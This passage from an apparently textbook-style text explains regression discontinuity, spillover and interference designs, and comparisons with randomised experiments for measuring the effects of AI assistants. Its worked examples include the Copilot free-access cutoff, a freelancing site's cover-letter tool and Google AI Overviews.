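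## Where do cutoffs decide who gets an assistant?

Bans and outages take an assistant away from everyone at once, so researchers have to look for a comparison group in another country or on another day. Some rules instead give an assistant only to people above a certain score or age, which puts the comparison group just across the line. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above such a cutoff with people just below it. (The comparison of counties along media-market borders follows the same idea, with a map in place of a score.)

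### A jump at the line

Suppose a university gives a free assistant to every student who scores at least 60 out of 100 on an entrance test. Students who get the assistant later write better essays than those who don't, mostly because they were stronger to begin with. But a student who scores 60 and a student who scores 59 are nearly alike, and only the one with 60 gets the assistant.

Economists call the test score the running variable. Write $X$ for the score, $c$ for the cutoff and $Y$ for the essay mark. In a sharp design, where the rule alone decides who has the assistant, the effect is

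$$
\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X=x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X=x] = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid X=c]
$$

The first and second limits are the average marks as scores approach 60 from above and from below. If these are 67 and 64, the assistant adds 3 marks.

The second equality depends on continuity, which means that average marks with the assistant and average marks without it must both change smoothly as scores pass 60. Continuity fails if something else also changes at 60, such as a scholarship with the same cutoff.

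Most assistants are open to anyone who will pay, so a cutoff usually changes how many people use one without fully deciding it. The design is then fuzzy, and researchers divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in use:

$$
\tau_{\text{fuzzy}} = \frac{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X=x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X=x]}{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[D \mid X=x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[D \mid X=x]}
$$

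If 30 percent of students just below 60 use an assistant and 80 percent of those just above do, the effect of use is $3/0.5 = 6$ marks. This is the Wald estimate at the cutoff, so it applies to compliers and relies on monotonicity and the exclusion restriction as well as continuity. *Legal aid eligibility and court outcomes* (2026) uses a fuzzy design for a means test at $400 a week because officials can still grant legal aid to some applicants earning more.

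Few students score exactly 59 or 60, so researchers fit a line on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the lines at the cutoff. They must choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff a student's score can be for the student to be included. A wide bandwidth gives more data, but if marks follow a curve, straight lines can produce a gap where none exists. Narrowing it avoids this but leaves fewer people, which makes the estimate less precise. Guido Imbens and Karthik Kalyanaraman proposed a common rule for choosing a bandwidth that balances these two errors. Careful researchers also report how the estimate changes with other bandwidths.

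Another danger is that people manipulate which side of the cutoff they fall on. If students with 59 can talk an examiner into one more mark, the students at 60 will include the most persistent ones. Justin McCrary's 2008 density test checks whether the number of people jumps at the cutoff, which would suggest manipulation. Studying harder doesn't undermine the design, because nobody can control their score to the exact mark.

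Even a flawless design measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. The university would learn how the assistant affects students who score about 60, but little about how it affects those who score 30 or 95.

### Free Copilot for popular projects

GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022 at $10 a month, but made it free for maintainers of popular open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It ranked the projects by a secret formula and set a cutoff for free access. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this cutoff to study how Copilot changes the way developers divide their work. Two of the five researchers worked for GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, and the team had GitHub's records of Copilot use.

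The running variable is the best rank that any of a developer's projects had reached so far, rescaled so that developers below zero qualified. Developers found out whether they qualified only when they applied. The researchers followed 187,489 developers over two years. Their main estimates cover the first year and the roughly 5,500 developers within 100 places of the cutoff, leaving out anyone who had tried Copilot before it went on sale.

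Eligibility raised the share of developers who ever used Copilot from 10.0 to 16.1 percent. The share of a developer's public activity spent on coding, which includes uploading code and starting projects, rose by 5.4 percentage points from 43.4 percent. The share spent on project management, which includes handling bug reports and reviewing other people's code, fell by 10.0 points from 40.2 percent. (*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025), a brief on the study from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, misreports these percentage-point changes as 5.4 and 10 percent.) Coding's share rose by 11.2 points among developers with newer accounts, compared with 2.5 among those with older ones.

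Hoffmann and colleagues argue that Copilot solved problems that developers would otherwise have taken to other people. They found no significant jump at the cutoff in the number of developers or in traits such as follower count. The test on the number of developers is imprecise and can't rule out a surplus of about a quarter on the eligible side. The secrecy of the formula is a better argument against manipulation, since developers could hardly aim for a cutoff they didn't know.

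The size of the effects is a bigger problem. Dividing the fall in project management by the rise in use gives

$$
\frac{-10.0}{6.1} \approx -1.6
$$

Taken literally, the estimate implies that developers who tried Copilot because it was free cut their project management share by about 160 percentage points, which is impossible because the share started at about 40 percent. If all these developers had given up project management, the average would have fallen by only about 2.5 points. Colleagues on the same projects may also have changed how they worked, but to explain the rest of the drop, this indirect effect would have to be three times the largest plausible direct effect.

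Sampling error doesn't explain it either. The first stage is weak, with a coefficient 2.7 times its standard error, which makes the F-statistic about 7. (The published F-statistic of 17.8 is probably for the whole regression.) But even if use rose by about 11 points, the top of the confidence interval, that would still mean a fall of more than 90 points for each new user.

Another result suggests that developers on the two sides of the cutoff differed to begin with. Eligible developers devoted 8.0 percent of their activity to "starring" projects (GitHub's version of bookmarking), compared with 3.5 percent for the others, and there is no obvious reason why a code-completion tool would double that share.

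The running variable may be partly responsible. Because it records a developer's best rank so far, developers can become eligible but never lose eligibility. Those who become eligible during the year have projects that are growing more popular, or have joined a popular project. Either could change how they spend their time, with or without Copilot.

Estimates are mostly smaller when they use narrower bandwidths or subtract differences measured in the year before Copilot went on sale. The figures for the second check, called difference-in-discontinuities, come from the 2025 version of the paper, in which Hoffmann and colleagues changed that check.

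| Method | Coding (points) | Project management (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, within 100 places of the line | +5.4 | −10.0 |
| Within about 50 places | +4.3 | −10.0 |
| Within 35 to 38 places | +2.3 | −5.1 |
| Difference-in-discontinuities, 2025 version | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Difference-in-differences, 2024 version | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The researchers present all of these as support for their result, and the direction is the same throughout. But the fall in project management is two thirds smaller in one comparison with the earlier year and nine tenths smaller in the other. Only the smallest estimate is comfortably below the rough ceiling of 2.5 points. The 2025 version also compares students, who got a free year of Copilot, with other users, who got a short trial. Coding rose by about 1.0 point among students relative to the others, and project management fell by 1.3.

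So free access to Copilot probably moved maintainers towards coding by about a point on average. The estimates of 5.4 and 10.0 points are too large to be effects of Copilot alone.

### A school split at the median

In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) planned from the start to subtract an earlier gap. They studied 635 students at an American middle school, all of whom practised mathematics with IXL, a program that adapts its questions to each student. In the spring, university students began tutoring them by video. Children who had scored below the median for their grade on the previous year's state test got a tutor who checked on them regularly, while the others had to ask for help.

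The cutoff therefore decided what kind of human help a child received. Children on both sides had the AI tutor, so the study can't measure the tutor's effect. The same design would work in a school that gave an assistant to only one of the groups.

In the autumn nobody had a human tutor, so any gap at the median must have had another cause. For example, the school might already have used the same test to assign extra lessons. Difference-in-discontinuities removes such a gap if it would have stayed the same:

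$$
\tau = \big(\text{jump at the cutoff in spring}\big) - \big(\text{jump at the cutoff in autumn}\big)
$$

Gurung and colleagues applied this by measuring each child's progress between the winter and spring tests, instead of the spring score alone. They divided that progress by the national norm for the child's grade. They found no sign of manipulation in the density test, as expected, since the children had taken the state test the year before.

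At the median, children whose tutors checked on them made less progress than the others, by 0.33 times normal progress, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.58). The researchers took this as a sign that the median was a good place to divide the school. But only 287 children were inside the bandwidth, so the data are consistent with any effect from a loss of about 1.5 times normal progress to a gain of about 0.8 times.

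Regular checks also seemed to help more among children further below the median. That pattern was not significant either (p = 0.25), and it relies on comparing children who are less alike, which the cutoff was supposed to avoid.

### Birthdays, phone offers and message limits

Age is an attractive running variable because people can't change their date of birth, although they can lie about it. In October 2025 Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. A researcher could compare people just under 18 with people just over.

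In many countries, people can also vote, buy alcohol and sign contracts once they turn 18. Subtracting the jump seen at 18 before November 2025 would remove these effects if they stayed the same. Evasion and errors are harder to deal with. Teenagers can enter a false date of birth or move to another app, and the company's checks can mistake an adult for a child. The researcher would need true ages from another source, such as a survey, and a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

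Another limit is that the comparison would measure only the effect of a short interruption on people who are almost adults. Someone a month short of 18 loses the chats for only a month. A 14-year-old loses them for years but is too far from the cutoff to be part of the comparison. No published study seems to have used this cutoff yet.

Jio's free Gemini subscription at first covered only customers aged 18 to 25, and its upper age limit was a better cutoff. Few laws or benefits change for Indians when they turn 26, so continuity is plausible. The lower limit has the usual problem that much else changes at 18. It is also hard for customers to lie about their age, because Jio checks identity documents when it registers them. However, many young people use a SIM card in a parent's name, so the registered age is not always the user's.

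The age cutoff lasted only about three weeks before Jio opened the offer to older customers on its unlimited 5G plans. Within days of Jio's launch, OpenAI also began giving Indians of any age a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan. So the difference in use at age 26 was probably small and brief, and nobody appears to have published an estimate from it.

Message limits on free plans make poor cutoffs for a natural experiment because users choose how many messages to send. A user who reaches the limit loses the assistant or gets a weaker model. Suppose the limit is 10 a day. The people who stop at 9 had finished, while those who reach 10 include everyone who wanted to send 15 or 50. The two groups differ sharply in how much they need the assistant, so continuity fails even though nobody misreported anything. People can control their message count exactly, as staff at the Chinese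 medical-device company did when they stopped at their query quota.

A company could learn more by changing the limit for randomly chosen users. Outside researchers could compare heavy users with light users before and after a public change, which is again difference-in-differences. There seem to be no studies that use a free plan's limit as a cutoff, and given the design's weaknesses, there is little reason to run one.

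### Why a launch date is a weak cutoff

Some studies use regression discontinuity in time, which treats a launch date as the cutoff and time as the running variable. They fit one line to the months before ChatGPT's release and another to the months after, and attribute any jump between them to ChatGPT. Catherine Hausman and David Rapson reviewed this approach in 2018 and warned that it is much weaker than ordinary regression discontinuity.

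A test-score cutoff separates different people who live through the same events. A launch date moves everyone across the cutoff at once, so nobody just after the launch can show what would have happened without it. The density test is also useless for dates, because days arrive at a steady rate whatever people do.

The other difficulty is that people take up a new assistant slowly. Suppose use grows by 0.1 percentage points a day and each user makes half as many web searches as before. Over the first two weeks, average use is about 0.7 percent, so searches fall by about 0.35 percent. A holiday can easily change searches by more than that. To find a larger effect, the researcher has to include months of data, and the periods being compared are then no longer nearly alike.

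Other events also happen on or soon after the cutoff date, as Google's ranking update and Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers did. The method works better for sudden losses of access, because an outage cuts use within minutes and leaves less time for anything else to change. Even then, a comparison group is more useful than a well-fitted line.

### When people aim for the line

A cutoff can also change the behaviour of people who are trying to reach it, and comparing the two sides of the line misses this. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, separate the two effects. Let $Y(p,d)$ be a person's outcome, where $p=1$ if a rule with a cutoff exists and $d=1$ if the person gets the reward. In simplified form,

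$$
Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)}_{\text{getting the reward}} + \underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{responding to the rule}}
$$

Regression discontinuity estimates only the first part. People on both sides of the cutoff faced the same rule, so their response to it cancels out.

Imai and colleagues applied this to an experiment in Malawi. In 2015, randomly chosen students could win about $10 if they finished in the top 15 percent on an exam, while a control group got no offer. Among students near the line, winning the money raised test scores the following year, but students' response to the rule lowered scores by more than twice as much, so the overall effect was negative. The researchers suggest that the demanding target discouraged students. Their estimate requires an assumption about how students would have ranked with and without the offer, which random assignment alone doesn't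 guarantee.

The same could happen if a company gave its best assistant only to its top salespeople. Those just above the cutoff might sell more than those just below, while everyone who had given up on reaching it sold less. Age limits avoid this problem because people can't change their age. GitHub mostly avoided it by keeping its formula secret. If it published the formula, maintainers might start trying to raise their rank, and a comparison at the cutoff would not measure how that changed their work.

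## What if one person's assistant changes another person's behaviour?

Rollouts, bans and cutoffs can give misleading estimates if some people's assistants change how the comparison group behaves. This problem, called interference, can arise even when the two groups are otherwise alike.

### When outcomes depend on other people

So far we have written a person's outcome as $Y_i(1)$ with an assistant and $Y_i(0)$ without one. In principle it could depend on everyone's treatment, which we can write as $Y_i(d_1, \dots, d_N)$ for a group of $N$ people. The no-interference assumption is that only the person's own treatment matters:

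$$
Y_i(d_1, \dots, d_N) = Y_i(d_i)
$$

Without some assumption of this kind, researchers can learn very little. Even among 20 people, there are 1,048,576 combinations of who has an assistant, and each person could behave differently in every one.

A common compromise is to write the outcome as $Y_i(d, p)$, where $d$ is the person's own treatment and $p$ is the share of others in the group who have the assistant. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, this assumes that how many of the others have the assistant matters, but not which ones. That assumption is plausible for strangers bidding for the same job, but less so in an office where everyone copies the same two people.

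Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran used this approach in 2008 to define the effects of vaccines, which can protect people who never receive them. In *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, Halloran (2024) explains the definitions using two populations. Similarly, suppose a share $p$ of the people in town A have an assistant, and nobody in the otherwise identical town B does.

| Effect | What it compares | Formula |
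|---|---|---|
| Direct | People with and without an assistant in town A | $Y(1,p) - Y(0,p)$ |
| Spillover | People without one in town A and people in town B | $Y(0,p) - Y(0,0)$ |
| Total | People with one in town A and people in town B | $Y(1,p) - Y(0,0)$ |
| Overall | Everyone in town A and everyone in town B | $p\,Y(1,p) + (1-p)\,Y(0,p) - Y(0,0)$ |

The total effect is the direct effect plus the spillover. The overall effect is $p$ times the direct effect, plus the spillover. When everyone in town A has an assistant, the total and overall effects are the same, and both equal the effect of a whole population having one.

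A comparison of people with and without an assistant in the same town measures only the direct effect, even if a coin toss decided who got one. The direct effect can also change as the assistant spreads, because it depends on $p$. An estimate from early 2023, when few people used ChatGPT, may therefore be wrong for a year when most people do.

### One error in each direction

Suppose a company has two similar offices where each person finishes 10 reports a week. It gives an assistant to half the staff in one office. Those staff now finish 13 reports a week, and their colleagues finish 12 because they copy templates made with the assistant. Comparing the two groups in that office gives an effect of 1 report, although average output there has risen by 2.5.

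Suppose 100 freelancers apply for 10 jobs, so each has a 10 percent chance. Half of them get a tool that writes better applications, and that half wins 7 of the jobs. Comparing the two halves shows a benefit of 8 percentage points, but employers still hire 10 people.

| | Office (reports a week) | Freelancers (chance of a job) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the assistant | 10 | 10% |
| Half have it: people with it | 13 | 14% |
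| Half have it: people without it | 12 | 6% |
| Direct effect | +1 | +8 points |
| Spillover | +2 | −4 points |
| Total effect on people with it | +3 | +4 points |
| Overall effect | +2.5 | 0 |

If all 100 freelancers had the tool, each would again have a 10 percent chance. Difference-in-differences doesn't correct either error, because it subtracts the change among people without the assistant, which the assistant partly caused.

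### Cover letters on a freelancing site

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com, where people bid for short remote jobs, released a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job in one click. Only members on the more expensive plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had. For *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), Cui, Dias and Ye studied 5.5 million applications for programming and marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured each letter's tailoring by counting the keywords it shared with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words.

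Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by 0.43 percentage points from a base of 7.02 percent. This estimate is only about twice its standard error, and the effect faded after two months. The estimate also depends on an adjustment for GPT-4, which OpenAI released five weeks before the tool. Cui and colleagues allow GPT-4 to have affected the two groups of members differently. Without that adjustment, the estimate is twice as large.

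Even if 0.43 points is the right size for the gap, it doesn't tell us how much the tool helped anyone. Members with access sent about 85 percent of all applications. Suppose employers made as many callbacks as before, so that one group's gains had to equal the other's losses. If the callback rate rose by $g$ points for members with access and fell by $l$ points for the rest, then

$$
0.85\,g = 0.15\,l, \qquad g + l = 0.43
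$$

which gives $g \approx 0.06$ and $l \approx 0.37$. Nearly all of the apparent benefit would then be harm to people without the tool. This is only an illustration, because employers can call back several people for one job and may have made more callbacks in total. But Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work.

The paper describes its estimate as a lower bound because the spillovers in this market are negative. It seems to be an upper bound instead, because the estimate subtracts the change among members without the tool, and subtracting their losses makes it larger.

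The tool also seems to have made tailored letters less valuable. After the release, the association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 percent, and that between tailoring and job offers by 79 percent, although only 17 percent of letters came from the tool. Employers gave slightly more weight to applicants' review scores, which favours established freelancers over newcomers.

Cui and colleagues use a model to explain how this harms people who write their own letters. An employer sees the quality of a letter, $h$, and tries to guess the applicant's ability, $q$. If average ability is 0, and ability and luck contribute equally to the variation in letters, the employer's best guess is

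$$
E[q \mid h] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(h - A\,g(h)\big)
$$

where $A$ is the amount that the tool adds to a letter and $g(h)$ is now the probability that the applicant had the tool, given the letter's quality. Take an applicant who writes a letter of quality 1. Before the tool exists, the employer's guess is 0.5. Suppose half of all applicants then get a tool that adds 1 to a letter. If this applicant isn't one of them, the employer sees the same letter, thinks there is a 56 percent chance that the tool helped, and lowers the guess to 0.22. With the tool, the applicant's letter has a quality of 2 and the guess is 0.66.

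The tool therefore appears to be worth 0.44, but the applicant gains only 0.16 compared with when nobody has it. The employer's average guess across all applicants stays the same because the tool doesn't make anyone better at the job.

The evidence that letters lost value comes from a before-and-after comparison, since every employer on the site received AI-written letters. Something else in 2023 could have contributed, although the results were similar after allowing for GPT-4's release. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a different measure of quality and also found a weaker link between good letters and success. Their data come from the same site, so their result supports the finding there but doesn't show that it holds elsewhere.

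When some applicants use AI, those who write their own letters could even benefit if employers know who used it. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learned of applicants' AI use valued good human-written letters more. AI improved the weaker applicants' letters most, but it didn't get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that influence recruiters less.

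### A doctor's other patients

The hospital experiment in *Directional AI Advice* tested for spillovers in face-to-face contact. The researchers randomly chose 117 of the 179 physicians at a hospital in Sichuan, China, and offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked appointments with those physicians online. Patients of the other 62 physicians didn't get the chatbot.

Patients' access to the chatbot changed what their physicians did. It lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87 percent, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. These changes were consistent with the chatbot's advice, which usually included warnings when it mentioned medicines but recommended tests without any caution 94.5 percent of the times it discussed them. The changes were larger among physicians who said they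 were open to what patients had learned elsewhere.

If these conversations had changed the physicians' general habits, their patients without the chatbot would also have received different care. The researchers tested this by comparing those patients with patients of the 62 other physicians. They found no significant differences in prescriptions, tests or return visits, and no lasting change in how the physicians practised after the experiment ended.

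This is evidence against large spillovers when few patients use a chatbot. Patients had used it before only 998 of the 11,666 visits to the 117 physicians, so each physician saw eight or nine such patients in a month on average. That may be too few to change how a physician prescribes. If half of their patients arrived with the same advice, physicians might change what they offer everyone.

The other 62 physicians also saw patients who had used AI. They guessed that 16 percent of their patients had consulted some AI tool before the visit, while the 117 physicians guessed 25 percent. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding one chatbot to whatever patients already used.

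### Wording that spreads

An assistant's wording can spread to people who don't use one more easily than its medical advice can. Suppose a manager drafts an announcement with ChatGPT, forty employees read it, and one who doesn't use ChatGPT repeats a phrase from it in a meeting. People may also change their idea of what is normal. If most emails in an office become long and polished, someone who writes their own may make them longer and more polished to avoid seeming curt.

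A simple model shows how much a comparison of users and non-users could miss. Let $y_i$ be how often a person says a word such as "delve", and $\bar y$ the average in their community. Suppose

$$
y_i = c + a\,d_i + b\,\bar y, \qquad 0 \le b < 1
$$

where $c$ is a constant, $a$ is the effect of the person's own assistant and $b$ is how strongly people follow the average. If a share $p$ of the community has an assistant, averaging both sides and solving for $\bar y$ gives

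$$
\bar y = \frac{c + a\,p}{1-b}
$$

Giving everybody an assistant when nobody had one before raises the average by $a/(1-b)$, but users and non-users differ only by $a$. If an assistant makes its user say "delve" two more times a month and $b$ is 0.5, comparing users with non-users gives an effect of 2, while giving everybody an assistant raises average use by 4.

Estimating $b$ from ordinary data is hard. Two friends who both say "delve" may have learned it from each other, or they may both work in publishing. Charles Manski described this difficulty in 1993 and called it the reflection problem. The podcast study can't separate imitation from direct use either, so the evidence for this kind of spillover is much weaker than the evidence from cover letters.

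### Who is exposed to whose assistant?

A better study would record who talks to whom. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, developed a general method for this using exposure mappings. An exposure mapping is a rule that converts everyone's treatment into the exposure that matters for one person:

$$
D_i = f(\mathbf{z}, \theta_i)
$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ lists who has an assistant and $\theta_i$ describes person $i$, for example by listing their friends. One exposure mapping sorts people into four groups by whether they have an assistant and whether at least one friend does. The no-interference assumption is another exposure mapping, in which friends make no difference.

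Even if a coin toss decides who gets an assistant, people with more friends are more likely to have a friend who gets one. The chance is 50 percent for a person with one friend and 99.9 percent for a person with ten. Simply comparing people who have such a friend with people who don't would therefore mostly compare sociable people with isolated ones.

Aronow and Samii correct this by weighting each person by the inverse of the probability of the exposure they received. Someone with three friends has a seven in eight chance of having a friend with an assistant, so they get a weight of 8/7 if they do and 8 if they don't. People with no friends can't be exposed in this way, so the comparison must leave them out. In a natural experiment nobody sets these probabilities, so the researcher must estimate them too.

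Aronow and Samii used the method to study an anti-conflict programme in middle schools. The experimenters randomly chose schools to host the programme and then students within those schools to take part, so Aronow and Samii could also study the participants' friends. Researchers could give assistants to students in the same way and check whether their friends' essays start to sound like the assistant.

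Researchers have to judge which mapping to use, and a wrong choice can mislead them. Suppose a researcher records students' friendships, but the students mainly pick up phrases from a teacher who uses ChatGPT. Some students counted as unexposed are then actually exposed. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) points out that the proofs behind methods like Aronow and Samii's depend on specifying the exposures correctly.

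### Treating whole places, or different shares of them

Researchers can compare whole groups instead of mapping every friendship, as the study of Facebook's rollout did. The estimate then includes spillovers within each group. But the groups must not affect one another, and as with the Change.org petitions, adding more people doesn't make up for having few groups. The estimate also combines gains and losses. In the freelancer example it would be zero, hiding the losses of the people without the tool.

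Varying the share of people treated can reveal those losses. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a French programme in which private agencies helped unemployed young graduates find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, then offered the programme to that share of its eligible job seekers, chosen at random.

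Among people without a job at the start, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job eight months later than those in the same areas who were not offered it. Researchers running an ordinary experiment would have reported this difference as the benefit. But people in those areas who were not offered the programme were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas without it. Subtracting this loss from the gain leaves a total effect of 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimated loss was only marginally significant.

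Even with 235 labour markets, Crépon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the losses grew as the share treated rose. Eligible graduates made up only about 19 percent of young job seekers, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25 to 75 percent raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by just 9.5 points. Fewer than half of the unemployed people with an offer took it up, so the share who received help rose by only about 4 points. A study of an AI assistant would have the same problem if few people used the assistant.

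The calculations also need an assumption about how spillovers work. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) explains that researchers can estimate the average effects in such a design without assuming that spillovers depend only on the share of people treated, but they need that assumption or a similar one to calculate valid standard errors.

In natural experiments, the share of people treated often varies without anyone planning it. On Freelancer.com, for example, the share of applicants with the cover-letter tool probably differed between job categories. A researcher could look at applicants without the tool and compare the change in their callbacks between categories where many rivals had it and categories where few did. Crépon and colleagues warn that such comparisons can be biased because nobody randomised the shares. Categories with many paying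 members may attract more professional freelancers, and ChatGPT may have changed the demand for their work in other ways.

Researchers also should not assume that one person's gain is always another's loss. Crépon and colleagues cite a study by Amanda Pallais of another online labour market, which found little sign that giving some workers a short job displaced others.

### Comparing by distance

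When spillovers fade with distance, researchers can compare untreated people near a treated place with untreated people further away. The study of Rwandan radio similarly estimated the effect of reception in neighbouring villages.

Suppose a city gives all its pupils an assistant, and some families stop paying for tutors. Tutors who live outside the city but teach there lose work. Their hours fall by 6 percent if they live in towns within 10 kilometres of the city, by 3 percent if they live 10 to 30 kilometres away, and by 1 percent if they live further out. A researcher who uses the furthest towns as the comparison will estimate falls of 5 and 2 percent, each one percentage point too small. Choosing towns even further away would reduce this error, but those towns may be less like the ones near the city.

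Distance in kilometres makes sense for tutors who travel to their pupils, but it is a poor measure for text. Australians could read American petitions on Change.org weeks before they had the drafting tool, and may have copied the Americans' style. If they did, the study would have understated how much the tool changed petitions. The number of steps between people in a social network might be a better measure, but researchers would need records of who reads whom.

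### Effects that every region shares

Comparisons between regions still miss any effect that reaches all of them equally. Write the outcome in region $r$ as

$$
Y_r = \alpha_r + \tau\,p_r + \kappa\,P
$$

where $\alpha_r$ is what the outcome would be without assistants, $p_r$ is the share of people in the region who use one and $P$ is the share in the whole country. Suppose nobody used an assistant at first. Subtracting region B's change from region A's then gives

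$$
\Delta Y_A - \Delta Y_B = \tau\,(p_A - p_B)
$$

The national effect, $\kappa P$, cancels out. In a difference-in-differences regression, the period constants absorb it. Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the comparison estimates the slope of the relationship between use and outcomes but not its level.

Suppose 60 percent of students in region A use an assistant and 20 percent in region B do. Using one cuts the time a student spends writing essays by an hour a week. The national exam board notices how many essays AI has written and replaces coursework with handwritten exams, which cuts every student's essay writing by another two hours a week. Average writing time falls by 2.6 hours in region A and 2.2 in region B. Dividing the 0.4-hour difference by the 40-point gap in use correctly gives a saving of one hour per user, but this estimate leaves out the two-hour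 fall that happened in both regions.

The comparison between languages on Wikipedia could have the same problem. If English articles lost editors along with readers, articles translated from English would eventually get worse too, and the comparison would leave out the shared part of the decline.

Comparing countries would capture the effect of a national exam board, but there are fewer countries and they are less alike. It would still miss worldwide effects, such as a new version of ChatGPT that changes how people write everywhere. Researchers can also model the whole market, as Galdin and Silbert do, and simulate it under different conditions, but the results depend on the model's assumptions about how employers and applicants behave. Otherwise researchers have to compare the whole market before and after the change, as Cui and colleagues did for the value of a tailored letter, and argue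 that nothing else explains the difference.

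## Do natural experiments agree with randomised ones?

A natural experiment can be wrong in ways that its own data don't reveal, so it helps to compare its result with a randomised experiment's on the same question. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 for an American job-training programme that had assigned places at random. When he replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys, the usual statistical corrections often produced estimates far from the experiment's.

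The best way to compare natural and randomised experiments on AI assistants is to look at how AI Overviews affect visits to other websites, because researchers have studied this effect with both methods.

### Hiding AI Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension recorded their searches and clicks and assigned each person at random to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the search links up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search.

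Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to other websites 0.38 times on average, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews the extension hid, a fall of 38 percent. In a revised version from June 2026, which PPC Land describes in detail, the averages are 0.37 and 0.62 and the fall is 39.8 percent. The later figure is preferable, though the difference is too small to matter here.

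Searches without an overview are a placebo test, because the extension had no overview to hide. The two groups clicked about equally often in these searches (0.63 and 0.66 times).

The April averages also reveal how misleading a simple comparison would have been. Among people who used Google as usual, searches with an overview led to 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one. This gap splits into an effect and selection, as in the example of the six office workers:

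$$
\underbrace{0.38-0.63}_{\text{raw gap: } -0.25} = \underbrace{0.38-0.61}_{\text{effect: } -0.23} + \underbrace{0.61-0.63}_{\text{selection: } -0.02}
$$

Selection bias was tiny, but nobody could have known that before the experiment. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, had made the simple comparison for 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a search link on 8 percent of result pages with an overview and 15 percent of pages without one. Overviews appeared more often for longer searches and for questions, so Chapekis and colleagues didn't claim overviews had caused the difference. The experiment suggests they probably caused most of it.

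The 39.8 percent applies only to searches with an overview, so websites lose a smaller share of clicks in total. Over two weeks, people who used Google as usual made about 51 clicks to other websites. Hiding overviews added about 7.6 clicks on the affected searches, so overviews reduced total clicks by about 13 percent. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they searched.

Hiding overviews didn't lower people's ratings of Google either. Both groups rated it about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding things. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors from publishers without making search more satisfying. This is a fair reading of the ratings, but more than 95 percent of people in both groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. A general rating of Google may also not reflect a few seconds saved on each search, and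 it doesn't measure whether people found the right answer.

### How 5 percent becomes 84

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions and found that overviews reduced visits from search engines by only about 5 percent. That figure covers all visits from search engines, most of which came from searches without an overview, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with the randomised result.

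Let $e$ be the share of search visits to English Wikipedia that would have come from searches showing an overview, and $\delta$ the fall among those visits. If other visits didn't change, then

$$
\text{overall fall} = e \times \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = \frac{\text{overall fall}}{e}
$$

Suppose 40 percent of the visits are American, 90 percent of searches use Google and 18 percent of Google searches show an overview. Then $e$ is $0.40 \times 0.90 \times 0.18 \approx 0.065$. Dividing the 5.45 percent fall in the German comparison by this gives

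$$
\delta = \frac{0.0545}{0.0648} \approx 0.84
$$

So the study with the much smaller headline figure implies an effect more than twice as large as the one the experiment found. The confidence interval around this 84 percent fall, which accounts only for sampling error, runs from about 50 to 117 percent, and a fall of more than 100 percent is impossible. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan don't do this division because they can't observe which searches showed an overview. They treat their estimate as similar to an intention-to-treat effect.

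The American share is about right. According to Statista's *Number of page views for Wikipedia.org English* (2023), Americans viewed just over 3 billion pages of English Wikipedia in November 2023, which is 40 percent if the worldwide total was about 7.5 billion. Google's 90 percent is a worldwide figure, but an error of a few points would hardly change the answer.

The 18 percent is the weakest input because it comes from Chapekis and colleagues' data for March 2025, while the Wikipedia study covers May to December 2024, when overviews may have been much rarer. Search Engine Land reported that overviews fell from 11 to 7 percent of the searches one marketing firm tracked in June 2024. Another firm, Semrush, put the share at 6.49 percent in January 2025. If the true figure for Wikipedia's readers was 7 percent, the implied effect would be a fall of 216 percent.

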